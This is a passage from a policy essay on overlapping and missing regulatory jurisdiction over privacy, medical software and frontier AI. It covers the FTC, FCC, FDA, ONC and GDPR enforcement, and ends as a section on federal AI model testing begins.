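State attorneys general could use their own consumer-protection laws throughout, and in 2019 Maine passed a privacy law specifically for broadband providers.

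Turf competition explains only a little of this. The FTC wanted jurisdiction over broadband back, and its staff supported the FCC's plan to return it in *Comment of the Staff of the Federal Trade Commission* (2017). But the FCC under Pai was giving up jurisdiction over a large industry, much as the CFTC did when it supported excluding most swaps from its statute. The changes in broadband's category followed changes in party control and a long disagreement about net neutrality. When AT&T challenged the FTC's authority, the FCC filed a brief supporting the FTC.

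The exemption did more damage. Congress had intended it to keep the two agencies from interfering with each other, but it also let the FCC remove a service from the FTC's jurisdiction by reclassifying it. New America's *Redrawing the Battle Lines in the ISP Privacy Debate* argued for repealing the exemption so that both agencies could oversee broadband providers.

The FCC still regulates mobile carriers' telephone service, and in 2024 it fined AT&T and Verizon more than $100 million after third parties gained access to customers' locations. The companies argued that the FCC had denied them a jury trial. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reported that carriers do not have to pay right away. If a carrier refuses, the Justice Department has to sue to collect. The FCC therefore won partly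 because it cannot enforce the fines itself.

### Health apps outside HIPAA

Health privacy could easily have had a similar gap. The main federal health privacy law, known as HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it. Many health apps and websites are outside HIPAA, even when they hold the same information as a doctor's file. (The regulation of some medical software as a device is a separate matter.)

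In 2009, Congress told the FTC to write a breach notification rule for companies that keep personal health records but are not covered by HIPAA. These companies must notify their customers and the FTC of a breach. The FTC did not enforce the rule for almost 14 years. In 2021 it issued a policy statement warning health apps that the rule applied to them, and in February 2023 it brought its first case, against GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts and online medical appointments.

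More than 55 million people had visited or used GoodRx's website or apps since January 2017. According to the FTC, the company promised never to share their health information with advertisers, then shared it with Facebook, Google and others. In August 2019, for example, GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought drugs for conditions such as heart disease, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to target them with ads. It also displayed a seal that falsely suggested it complied with HIPAA.

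The FTC treated GoodRx's own unauthorized sharing as a "breach", even though no hacker was involved. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Imposes $1.5 Million Civil Penalty* described this interpretation as broader than the word's usual meaning. GoodRx settled, so no court ruled on the interpretation, but the FTC wrote it into the rule in 2024.

GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, less than three cents for each person who had used its services. It also agreed to a permanent ban on sharing health data for advertising, which probably matters more. The FTC acted late, since a consumer group had exposed the sharing in February 2020.

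Still, the health law was better designed than the common-carrier exemption. It put companies that HIPAA left out under the FTC, so they did not escape both agencies. HHS could not remove health apps from the FTC's jurisdiction by reclassifying them, as the FCC had done with broadband. The FTC also had little competition for this work, and the delay of about five years after health apps became common is easier to blame on caution or limited staff than on another agency.

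### California and the spread of state laws

Because there is no general federal privacy law, states have written their own. In 2018 California passed the first comprehensive consumer privacy law, which gives residents the right to see and delete data that companies hold about them and to stop its sale. In 2020 its voters strengthened the law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, the first American agency devoted to privacy. The agency and the state's attorney general can both enforce the law.

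By August 2025 at least 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025). Quinlan reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026) that Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have since passed laws that take effect in 2027, and that a broader one in Vermont takes effect in 2028. Most of these laws give consumers similar rights, but the details differ. Delaware, for instance, will require businesses to vet third parties that receive personal data.

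States have acted against large technology companies both together and alone, though Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons would suggest that each might leave the job to the others. Forty states won $391.5 million from Google in 2022 over its tracking of users' locations. Texas alone won $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over facial recognition. In 2025 the California agency and seven state attorneys general formed a group to coordinate investigations. California, Colorado and Connecticut then jointly looked for businesses that ignored browser signals opting users out of the sale of their data.

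Most state attorneys general are elected, and a large settlement is good publicity, so they have more reason to act than the officials in Buzbee's examples. Sharing an investigation also lowers each state's costs. These cases show that many enforcers can work together against a famous company, but they give little evidence of whether anyone is watching little-known ones.

### Why Congress has not passed a privacy law

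The parties in Congress have mostly agreed that Americans should have a general privacy law. They disagree about whether it should preempt stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that break it.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 compromised on both preemption and private lawsuits. It would have preempted most state privacy laws but preserved sixteen categories of state law, along with statutes such as Illinois's law on biometric data. Individuals could have sued, but only starting two years after enactment. The bill cleared its House committee 53 to 2. Then Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that it was weaker than California's law, and it never reached a vote in the full House.

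The bill offers a rare chance to separate an agency's concern for turf from its views on policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152*, it would have let the California agency enforce the federal law in the same way as the state's own. The agency opposed the bill anyway, which suggests it wanted more than a role in enforcement. However, it would have lost most of its power to write privacy rules, so some of its opposition may still have been about turf.

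The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 made different compromises. It would have let individuals sue immediately, but it did not expressly preserve Illinois's biometric law. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) reports that the California agency wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the bill preempted too little and objected to private lawsuits. House leaders also objected to the bill, and the committee canceled its vote in June 2024.

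The Chamber's position is what theories of defensive preemption predict for an industry facing a growing number of state laws.

House Republicans tried again in April 2026 with the SECURE Data Act, which does not let individuals sue. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and it would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*. The 2022 and 2024 bills would have preempted state laws "covered by" their provisions, a phrase that courts interpret more narrowly. In a 1993 case about a fatal train accident, the Supreme Court held that federal speed limits covered the subject of unsafe speed, so the victim's widow could not sue under state law over the train's speed. But the Court also held that a federal manual on the appearance of warning signs did not prevent a claim that the crossing had too few warnings.

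The bill would also apply to common carriers. The law firm bulletin *SECURE Act* notes that they are otherwise exempt from the FTC's jurisdiction. The bill would therefore close the old gap between the FTC and the FCC, while removing many of the state laws that have partly filled it.

All 11 of the bill's sponsors were Republicans, and LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) recorded no action after its referral to committee. At a June hearing, Republicans argued for one national standard and Democrats for keeping stronger state protections. By late September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". Any bill Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

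Narrower legislation has done somewhat better. In June, House members from both parties agreed on changes to a children's internet safety bill that included provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

### Europe's one-stop-shop

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Each country has its own regulator, but a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with one, its *lead supervisory authority*. This arrangement, called the one-stop-shop, spares companies from answering to more than two dozen regulators about the same conduct.

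A company's lead regulator is the one in the country of its *main establishment*. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides how and why the company uses personal data. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European bases in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for much of the industry.

A company needs more than an office in Dublin to get an Irish lead regulator. In January 2019 France's regulator fined Google €50 million for not explaining clearly how it used people's data and not getting valid consent for personalized ads. The French regulator could take the case because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet have the power to make decisions about that data. Without a main establishment in the EU, Google had no lead regulator, so any EU country's regulator could act. The day after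 the fine, Google made its Irish company legally responsible for most European users' data. This change, which Google had announced before the fine, gave it an Irish lead regulator from then on.

Other regulators and campaigners soon complained that Ireland's regulator was too slow and too lenient. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that the regulator had yet to produce a draft decision in 98% of the 164 major cases it led. The regulator disputed the figure. In May 2021 the European Parliament called for legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly.

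The one-stop-shop has a safeguard against a lenient lead regulator. After investigating, the lead regulator must send a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, settles the dispute by a binding vote. The board has repeatedly made Ireland's regulator impose larger fines.

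| Company and date of decision | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, December 2020 | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, September 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, over advertising, January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, over transfers of data to the US, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

In the Facebook case the board also rejected Ireland's view that the company could treat personalized advertising as part of its contract with users, so the two disagreed about what the law allowed as well as the size of the fine.

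These four cases are unusual because the board votes on the amount of a fine only if another regulator objects. Ireland's fines of €310 million against LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million against TikTok in 2025 drew no objections. By January 2025, Ireland had imposed about €3.5 billion in GDPR fines, far more than any other country, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Ireland may have become stricter on its own, or it may have learned what the other regulators would accept. Its total also reflects how many large companies it supervises.

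Some of the friction was about turf. When the board decided the Facebook case, it also told Ireland to open a wider investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data. The Irish regulator sued, arguing that the board had no power to order a national regulator to investigate. The two could have had this dispute even if both had thought the investigation worthwhile. The EU's General Court ruled for the board in January 2025.

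Regulators in other countries have found ways to act without going through Ireland's. In January 2022, France fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million under a separate law on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. The one-stop-shop does not apply to that law. This approach restored some of the overlap between regulators that the GDPR had removed.

The board can vote to correct a lead regulator's weak decision, but it can't make the regulator issue a decision. To address this, the EU adopted a regulation in late 2025 that sets deadlines for cross-border cases from April 2027. The lead regulator will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. It must also share its view of the main issues with other regulators earlier. The WhatsApp case might have taken just as long under these rules, because Ireland circulated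 its draft about 24 months after opening the investigation, within the 27-month limit for complex cases. The reform should help more with cases that have been stuck for years, but it doesn't change how a company gets its lead regulator.

### Did companies choose Ireland for its regulator?

Tax is the obvious alternative explanation. Ireland has taxed most company profits at 12.5% since 2003, well below the rate in France or Germany, and it also has an English-speaking workforce. Google opened its Dublin office in 2003, and Facebook chose the city for its international headquarters in 2008. The European Commission did not propose the one-stop-shop until 2012, so these companies could hardly have moved to Ireland to benefit from it.

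The regulator may still have had some influence on where companies put their headquarters. Under the earlier EU privacy law, the location of a company's offices could determine which country's rules applied, and Facebook successfully argued in a German court in 2013 that Irish law applied to it. But companies probably didn't choose a headquarters mainly for this reason, because the tax savings were so much larger.

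Amazon's experience also fits the tax explanation. It based its European business in Luxembourg, another country known for favorable tax treatment, but low taxes did not mean lenient privacy enforcement. In 2021 Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million, then the largest GDPR fine.

That companies have stayed in Ireland despite large fines is weaker evidence than it seems, because moving would be expensive and the board could also overrule a lenient regulator elsewhere. The main remaining advantage of a lenient lead regulator is delay, which can be valuable to a company that earns money every month from a disputed practice.

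Even if tax brought the companies to Ireland, their presence could have weakened enforcement. Ten companies, mostly foreign-owned, paid more than half of Ireland's corporation tax in 2022, so the government had a good reason not to upset them. The regulator is legally independent, but the government sets its budget. The regulator had about 30 staff in 2014 and more than 200 by the end of 2023. Slow decisions in the GDPR's early years could therefore reflect a small office facing some of the world's richest companies, a reluctance to confront them, or both.

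Newer companies chose their European bases after the one-stop-shop was in place. Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, when OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU. In February 2024 OpenAI made an Irish company responsible for European users' data, and the Irish regulator became its lead authority. Dublin's tax and hiring advantages could explain this move too, but OpenAI also gained protection from separate action by each national regulator. It would have gained the same protection in any other EU country, so the move is better evidence that companies value having one regulator than that they seek a lenient one.

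## Medical software: the FDA, other health agencies and the states

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that a medical device works before anyone sells it. If a program does not count as a device, its developer can sell it without the FDA's permission, and often no other agency can demand similar evidence. The boundary between devices and other software therefore matters even more than the one between securities and futures, where a product outside one regulator's jurisdiction was usually within the other's.

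Federal law's broad definition of a device covers software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, as Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains. Whether software qualifies depends heavily on the developer's stated purpose, so an ordinary spreadsheet probably becomes a device if it is sold as an insulin-dose calculator. The FDA clears most devices by comparing them with similar products already on sale. It requires more evidence for new kinds of device and the most for high-risk ones.

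### The three-agency plan of 2014

A wireless heart monitor that sends readings to a patient's electronic record can involve three agencies. Dorsey & Whitney (2014) described how the agencies divided the work. The FDA oversaw the safety and effectiveness of devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which, like the FDA, is part of HHS, set standards for electronic records and ran a program to certify them. The FCC authorized radio equipment.

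In 2012 Congress told the FDA to prepare a joint strategy with the ONC and the FCC. The strategy had to promote innovation, protect patients and avoid "regulatory duplication" (quoted in FDA, 2014). The resulting *FDASIA Health IT Report* (2014) sorted software by what it did and how much harm it could cause. Billing software needed no new oversight. The FDA would concentrate on software that worked like a conventional device, such as programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan. "Health management" functions, including most software that helps doctors make decisions, fell between these two categories. The FDA said it would generally leave them alone, even if they met the legal definition of a device.

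Ropes & Gray's *FDA, ONC and FCC Issue Draft Report on the Regulation and Oversight* (2014) called this a relatively "light touch", and Morgan Lewis' *Health IT Update FDASIA HealthIT Report Issued* noted that the agencies proposed no new regulations. They did propose that ONC create a public-private Health IT Safety Center where agencies and companies would share safety information, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Publishes FDASIA Health IT Report*. ONC later asked for $5 million for the center, but Congress did not provide it and the center never opened. The agencies had agreed on who should look after the middle category, so the lack of oversight there was due more to a lack of funding than to competition between them.

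### The Cures Act and its four criteria

Some members of Congress wanted to limit the FDA by statute. McDermott Will & Emery described two bills from this period, the SOFTWARE Act and the PROTECT Act, that would have ended its jurisdiction over health software they classed as low-risk. Congress adopted a version of the idea in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Under the act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and other legal guides set out:

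1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It gives or supports recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

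A program that lists treatments for high blood pressure and links to the guideline behind each one meets all four criteria. A program that reads X-rays fails the first, which helps explain why radiology accounted for about three quarters of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list in mid-2025. An app that tells patients which drug to take fails the third. The fourth is hard for machine learning to meet, because a doctor may see every input to a model and still have no practical way to check how the model combined them.

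Congress chose this gap, reasoning that software meeting the criteria resembles a textbook, with a trained reader as the safeguard. Critics reply that busy people tend to accept a computer's suggestion, a habit called automation bias. The act lets the FDA resume regulating a particular kind of software, but only after formally finding that the software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

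The FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly in its September 2022 guidance. Software that gave a risk score for a specific disease, or a single recommendation instead of a list of options, would generally fail the third criterion. Software for urgent decisions would also remain a device, because a doctor would not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The statute does not mention risk scores or urgency, and an industry coalition petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw the guidance.

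In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on clinical decision support software. Among other changes, it said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision made no fundamental change, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) predicts that more products will reach the market without FDA review. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew its guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software the day after the revision.

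The FDA's withdrawal looks like a change of policy. The statute was the same in 2022 and 2026, and no other agency had claimed the territory that the FDA gave up, but the FDA's leadership had changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote Commissioner Marty Makary's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and note that the agency, unusually, did not seek public comment first.

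### The Epic sepsis model, 2018–2022

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients often need antibiotics within hours. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, built a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It developed the model with data from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although it had no FDA clearance and there was little published evidence of how well it worked.

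In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, which tested it on patients whose data had not been used to build it. They compared the model's scores before the onset of sepsis with what later happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%.

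At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, its sepsis model would have raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 of those stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

Researchers often summarize a model's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

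These figures describe an early version of the model at one health system, and Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Even an inaccurate model may be useful if it makes staff act sooner. In a randomized study of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues reported in 2022 that staff who received the model's alerts gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for usual care.

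Of the federal agencies, only the FDA could have required a test like Michigan's before hospitals used the model. Epic could have argued that the Cures Act excluded the model, but the model probably failed the Act's fourth criterion for exclusion because doctors could not readily review the basis for its scores. The FDA had published only drafts of its interpretation by 2021. Its 2022 guidance listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device, and the 2026 revision still treated software that issues such urgent alerts as a device.

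In 2024 the FDA authorized its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by Prenosis, which had tested the tool on patients from outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists the measures in the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, which include most of those in the Michigan study, such as sensitivity (the share of real cases a model catches) and predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct).

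The table shows what the two health agencies could require of a sepsis alert that a records vendor supplied.

| Period | FDA | ONC |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2016 | Could treat it as a device, but left most decision support alone | Nothing specific to predictive models |
| December 2016 to September 2022 | Could require evidence if the alert failed any of the four criteria; interpretation still in draft | Nothing specific to predictive models |
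| September 2022 to December 2024 | Could require evidence; guidance listed sepsis alarms as devices | Nothing specific to predictive models |
| January 2025 to December 27, 2026 | Could require evidence | Disclosure of 31 facts, and risk management |
| From December 28, 2026 | Could require evidence | Nothing specific to predictive models |

Hospitals could use the Epic model for years before anyone published a large independent test of it. An unclear statute and the FDA's decision to leave most decision-support software alone explain this better than turf competition does, because no rival regulator kept the FDA away from the model.

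### ONC withdraws its labels for predictive tools

ONC cannot decide whether a medical algorithm is safe enough to sell, but it has considerable influence through its certification program for records software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) notes that the program is voluntary for vendors. But hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, so vendors have a strong reason to seek certification.

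In a rule it issued in December 2023, ONC used this influence to make vendors explain their predictive tools. From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 facts about each tool, including who developed and funded it, what data it was trained on, how it was validated and how well it performed. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, the duty applied to any predictive tool that a vendor supplied with its certified product, even if another company had developed it. Akin Gump's *ONC Proposes Sweeping Health IT Certification Program Requirements* had compared the proposed rule to FDA standards.

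A label like this could have warned hospitals about the Epic model. However, ONC set no minimum accuracy and did not require anyone to carry out a test like Michigan's. A vendor could comply by stating that no information on external validation was available, which would show hospitals that such a test was missing.

A year after the labels became mandatory, ONC proposed to abolish them. It cited a lack of proven clinical usefulness and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Nelson Mullins (2025) described the labels as among the only federal transparency protections for medical AI. In the final rule of October 2026, ONC cut 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. That was fewer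 than the 34 it had proposed cutting, but it still removed the labels. It also removed vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, including monitoring for declining performance, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, welcomed several of the rule's changes. A large majority of public comments on the labels opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients. Some commenters replied that the labels were mainly for the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small hospital may struggle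 to get it from a large vendor.

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. But the Cures Act put much decision-support software outside the FDA's authority. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to look for bias in the tools they use, so a hospital could comply while using a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

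This is the closest medical software comes to a gap in which each body leaves the work to another, but it is still mostly a policy choice. The FDA and ONC belong to the same department, and both loosened their rules in 2026 under the same president, so there is little sign that either was protecting its jurisdiction. Divided authority made the choice easier to defend, because ONC could point to the FDA. A single office with both jobs would have had to argue that nobody needed to check these tools. In June, HHS leaders said that responses to an earlier request for information showed the health sector wanted the department to coordinate its AI strategy across its agencies (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

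The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), another HHS agency, can check software through its contracts. In a six-state pilot called WISeR, CMS pays vendors to use AI in deciding whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained in a lawsuit. CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%. CMS had collected this information, though it did not publicize the demands.

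### Laboratory-developed tests

CMS also inspects medical laboratories under a 1988 statute known as CLIA. A *laboratory-developed test* is one that a single laboratory designs and performs itself. Many of these tests use software, for instance to estimate cancer risk from genetic data. CMS checks a laboratory's staff and procedures, and whether its tests measure what they are supposed to. It does not check clinical validity, which is whether a result gives useful information about the patient's health.

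The FDA reviews the clinical validity of test kits that manufacturers sell. It had long said that it could do the same for laboratory-developed tests but generally chose not to. In 2020 HHS ordered the FDA not to require review of these tests without first writing a formal rule, then reversed the order in 2021. Congress considered a new system in 2022 but did not pass it. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased out its policy of generally not reviewing these tests over four years. It expected the rule to affect about 1,200 laboratories but planned to exempt most existing tests from review before sale.

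CMS did not want to regulate the tests, although the laboratories argued that Congress had given the job to it and not to the FDA. In January 2024 officials from both agencies published a joint statement supporting the FDA's plan and saying that CMS lacked the expertise to review whether the tests worked. This fits James Q. Wilson's account of agencies avoiding tasks far from their central mission. The laboratories were using one agency's statute against another agency, much as the Chicago Board of Trade had used the CFTC's, but CMS, unlike the CFTC, sided with the other agency.

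On March 31, 2025, Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the rule in a case brought by the American Clinical Laboratory Association and others. He held that a device is a physical product and that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, which Congress had written CLIA to regulate. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally removed the rule that September.

No federal agency now routinely reviews the clinical validity of these tests before patients receive them. Jordan's reading is that Congress chose to leave that gap, while the FDA's is that Congress gave it authority over the tests in 1976 and a court took it away. Under either reading, rivalry with CMS did not cause the gap. New York closes part of it by reviewing tests that laboratories perform on samples from the state. The FDA had planned to accept New York's approval in place of its own review.

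### Utah lets a chatbot renew prescriptions

The distinction between products and professional services has also become important for AI that treats patients, because the FDA regulates medical technology while states license doctors. In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic begin renewing prescriptions through an AI chatbot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Doctronic's executives consider the chatbot part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

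The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. It can then send a renewal to a pharmacy or refer the patient to one of the company's doctors. Doctors review every renewal in the first phase, but as of July the company expected to move to full automation soon.

Utah could do this because its "regulatory sandbox" program lets officials waive state laws, but not federal ones, for selected AI companies. The chatbot deals directly with patients and affects their treatment, so it would probably fail the Cures Act's third criterion, especially once doctors stop reviewing its decisions. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said that it had not authorized any AI chatbots, but AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the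 agency had signaled it did not plan to intervene.

Utah's trial therefore leaves the FDA's legal authority intact but makes it less important in practice. A later commissioner could still demand evidence from Doctronic, but that would be harder if many patients had come to depend on the service. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and potential benefits of generative AI in patient care, as Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*. The agency has not decided how it will treat such products.

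Federal drug law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", and state law determines who has a license. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill Congress has not passed, would let an AI system prescribe only if a state authorized it and the FDA had cleared or approved it, so either level of government could veto its use.

The trial also caused a dispute inside Utah. The state's AI office arranged it, and a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees it. The head of the medical licensing board, Alan Smith, told Perrone that members had learned of the trial from the news. In March, eleven of them asked the state to halt the trial.

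Any licensing board would have a turf grievance if it were left out of a decision so close to its main work. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, attributes resistance to medical AI mainly to economic fears. But Smith also raised a specific medical risk: the 190 eligible drugs included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. The state has since removed several drugs from the list.

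The evidence available in July could not settle that argument. Doctronic's only published study, which its own scientists wrote, compared the AI's diagnoses with doctors' in 500 online consultations and found that they matched 80% of the time. This provides little evidence about whether renewals are safe. Utah's AI office said the chatbot had so far been too cautious, often referring simple cases to doctors.

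Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for medical AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license it, many based on a Cicero Institute template. A company cannot use Utah's waiver to treat patients in a state that forbids the service, but it can start in the most permissive states and use its record there to seek approval elsewhere.

### State laws on medical AI

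Other states have passed laws that restrict medical AI. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone decide that care is medically unnecessary. A licensed professional must make that decision. Another California law requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed professional reviewed it. A third, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that they are licensed health professionals, and the state's licensing boards can enforce it.

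Illinois went further in August 2025, banning AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists can still use it for tasks such as scheduling. Nevada passed similar limits that year. Texas requires health providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

These laws mostly govern who makes a decision and what patients know about it. None would have required Epic to test its sepsis model before selling it. The 1976 device law might block a state from setting its own accuracy standards, because it preempts state requirements that differ from federal ones. The Supreme Court applied this preemption in 2008 to devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review, but in 1996 it had given states much more leeway over devices cleared by comparison with older ones. Most AI devices are cleared by comparison, so states probably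 have more room to act than the text of the law suggests. The preemption does not apply to software that is not a device.

### Where the agencies worked together

The FDA and CMS have cooperated successfully through a program called parallel review. Normally, the FDA decides whether to approve a product, and then CMS decides whether Medicare should pay for it. In parallel review, they examine the evidence at the same time. On the day in 2014 that the FDA approved Cologuard, a home test for colon cancer, CMS proposed to cover it. The agencies did the same in 2017 for a genetic test that helps doctors choose cancer treatments. This fits Busuioc's theory, because each agency still made its own decision and neither threatened the other's role.

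Overlap also helped expose Theranos, a company that falsely claimed it could run many tests on a few drops of blood. After a whistleblower complained and reporters began investigating in 2015, FDA inspectors found that the company was using an uncleared device to collect blood. CMS inspectors separately found serious failures in its California laboratory, and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in 2016. The agencies looked at different things under different statutes, the kind of duplication Landau favored. But the company had been selling tests to the public since 2013, so having two agencies did not guarantee early detection.

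In a smaller project to address confusion among developers, the FTC, the FDA, ONC and the HHS office that enforces HIPAA published a shared online questionnaire in 2016. It shows makers of health apps which federal laws may apply to them. No agency had to give up jurisdiction.

Agencies can also cooperate to reduce oversight. In December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO, linked to a CMS program that pays for technology to help people manage chronic conditions. The FDA may let selected companies offer digital devices through that program before they meet some of the FDA's usual requirements, provided they collect data on how patients fare. This could produce better evidence than the FDA would otherwise get, but patients will use the devices while the companies are still gathering it.

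## Federal agencies and frontier AI since 2023

No statute assigns the testing of frontier AI models to a particular agency, so federal officials have mostly competed for roles that the president can assign and withdraw. Their disputes have produced few court rulings or published letters, unlike those between the SEC and the CFTC. Reporters learned much of the story from anonymous officials and company employees, who often had an interest in how it was told.

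From 2023 to 2025 the Commerce Department had few visible rivals in overseeing frontier AI. Its standards agency, NIST, housed the new AI Safety Institute, and in January 2025 Commerce's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights under export control. President Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, ending its reporting thresholds for the most powerful models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. In May 2025 Commerce said it would also rescind the diffusion rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The institute, by then called CAISI, kept testing models by agreement with developers. While the White House treated AI mainly as an industry to promote, other agencies probably saw little to gain from taking over this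 work.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first large federal dispute of 2026 was between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed early in the year, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before applied this designation to an American business. The designation kept Anthropic's models out of the military and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

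Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that the government's parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. Because the rulings concern different laws, neither formally cancels the other.

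The disagreement was over what the military could do with Anthropic's models. No other agency claimed the right to set the Pentagon's contract terms, so this was not turf competition. But it left the government divided over the company. Within months, while the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic as a risk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was working with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles to bring it back into discussions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

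### Commerce and the intelligence agencies compete to test models

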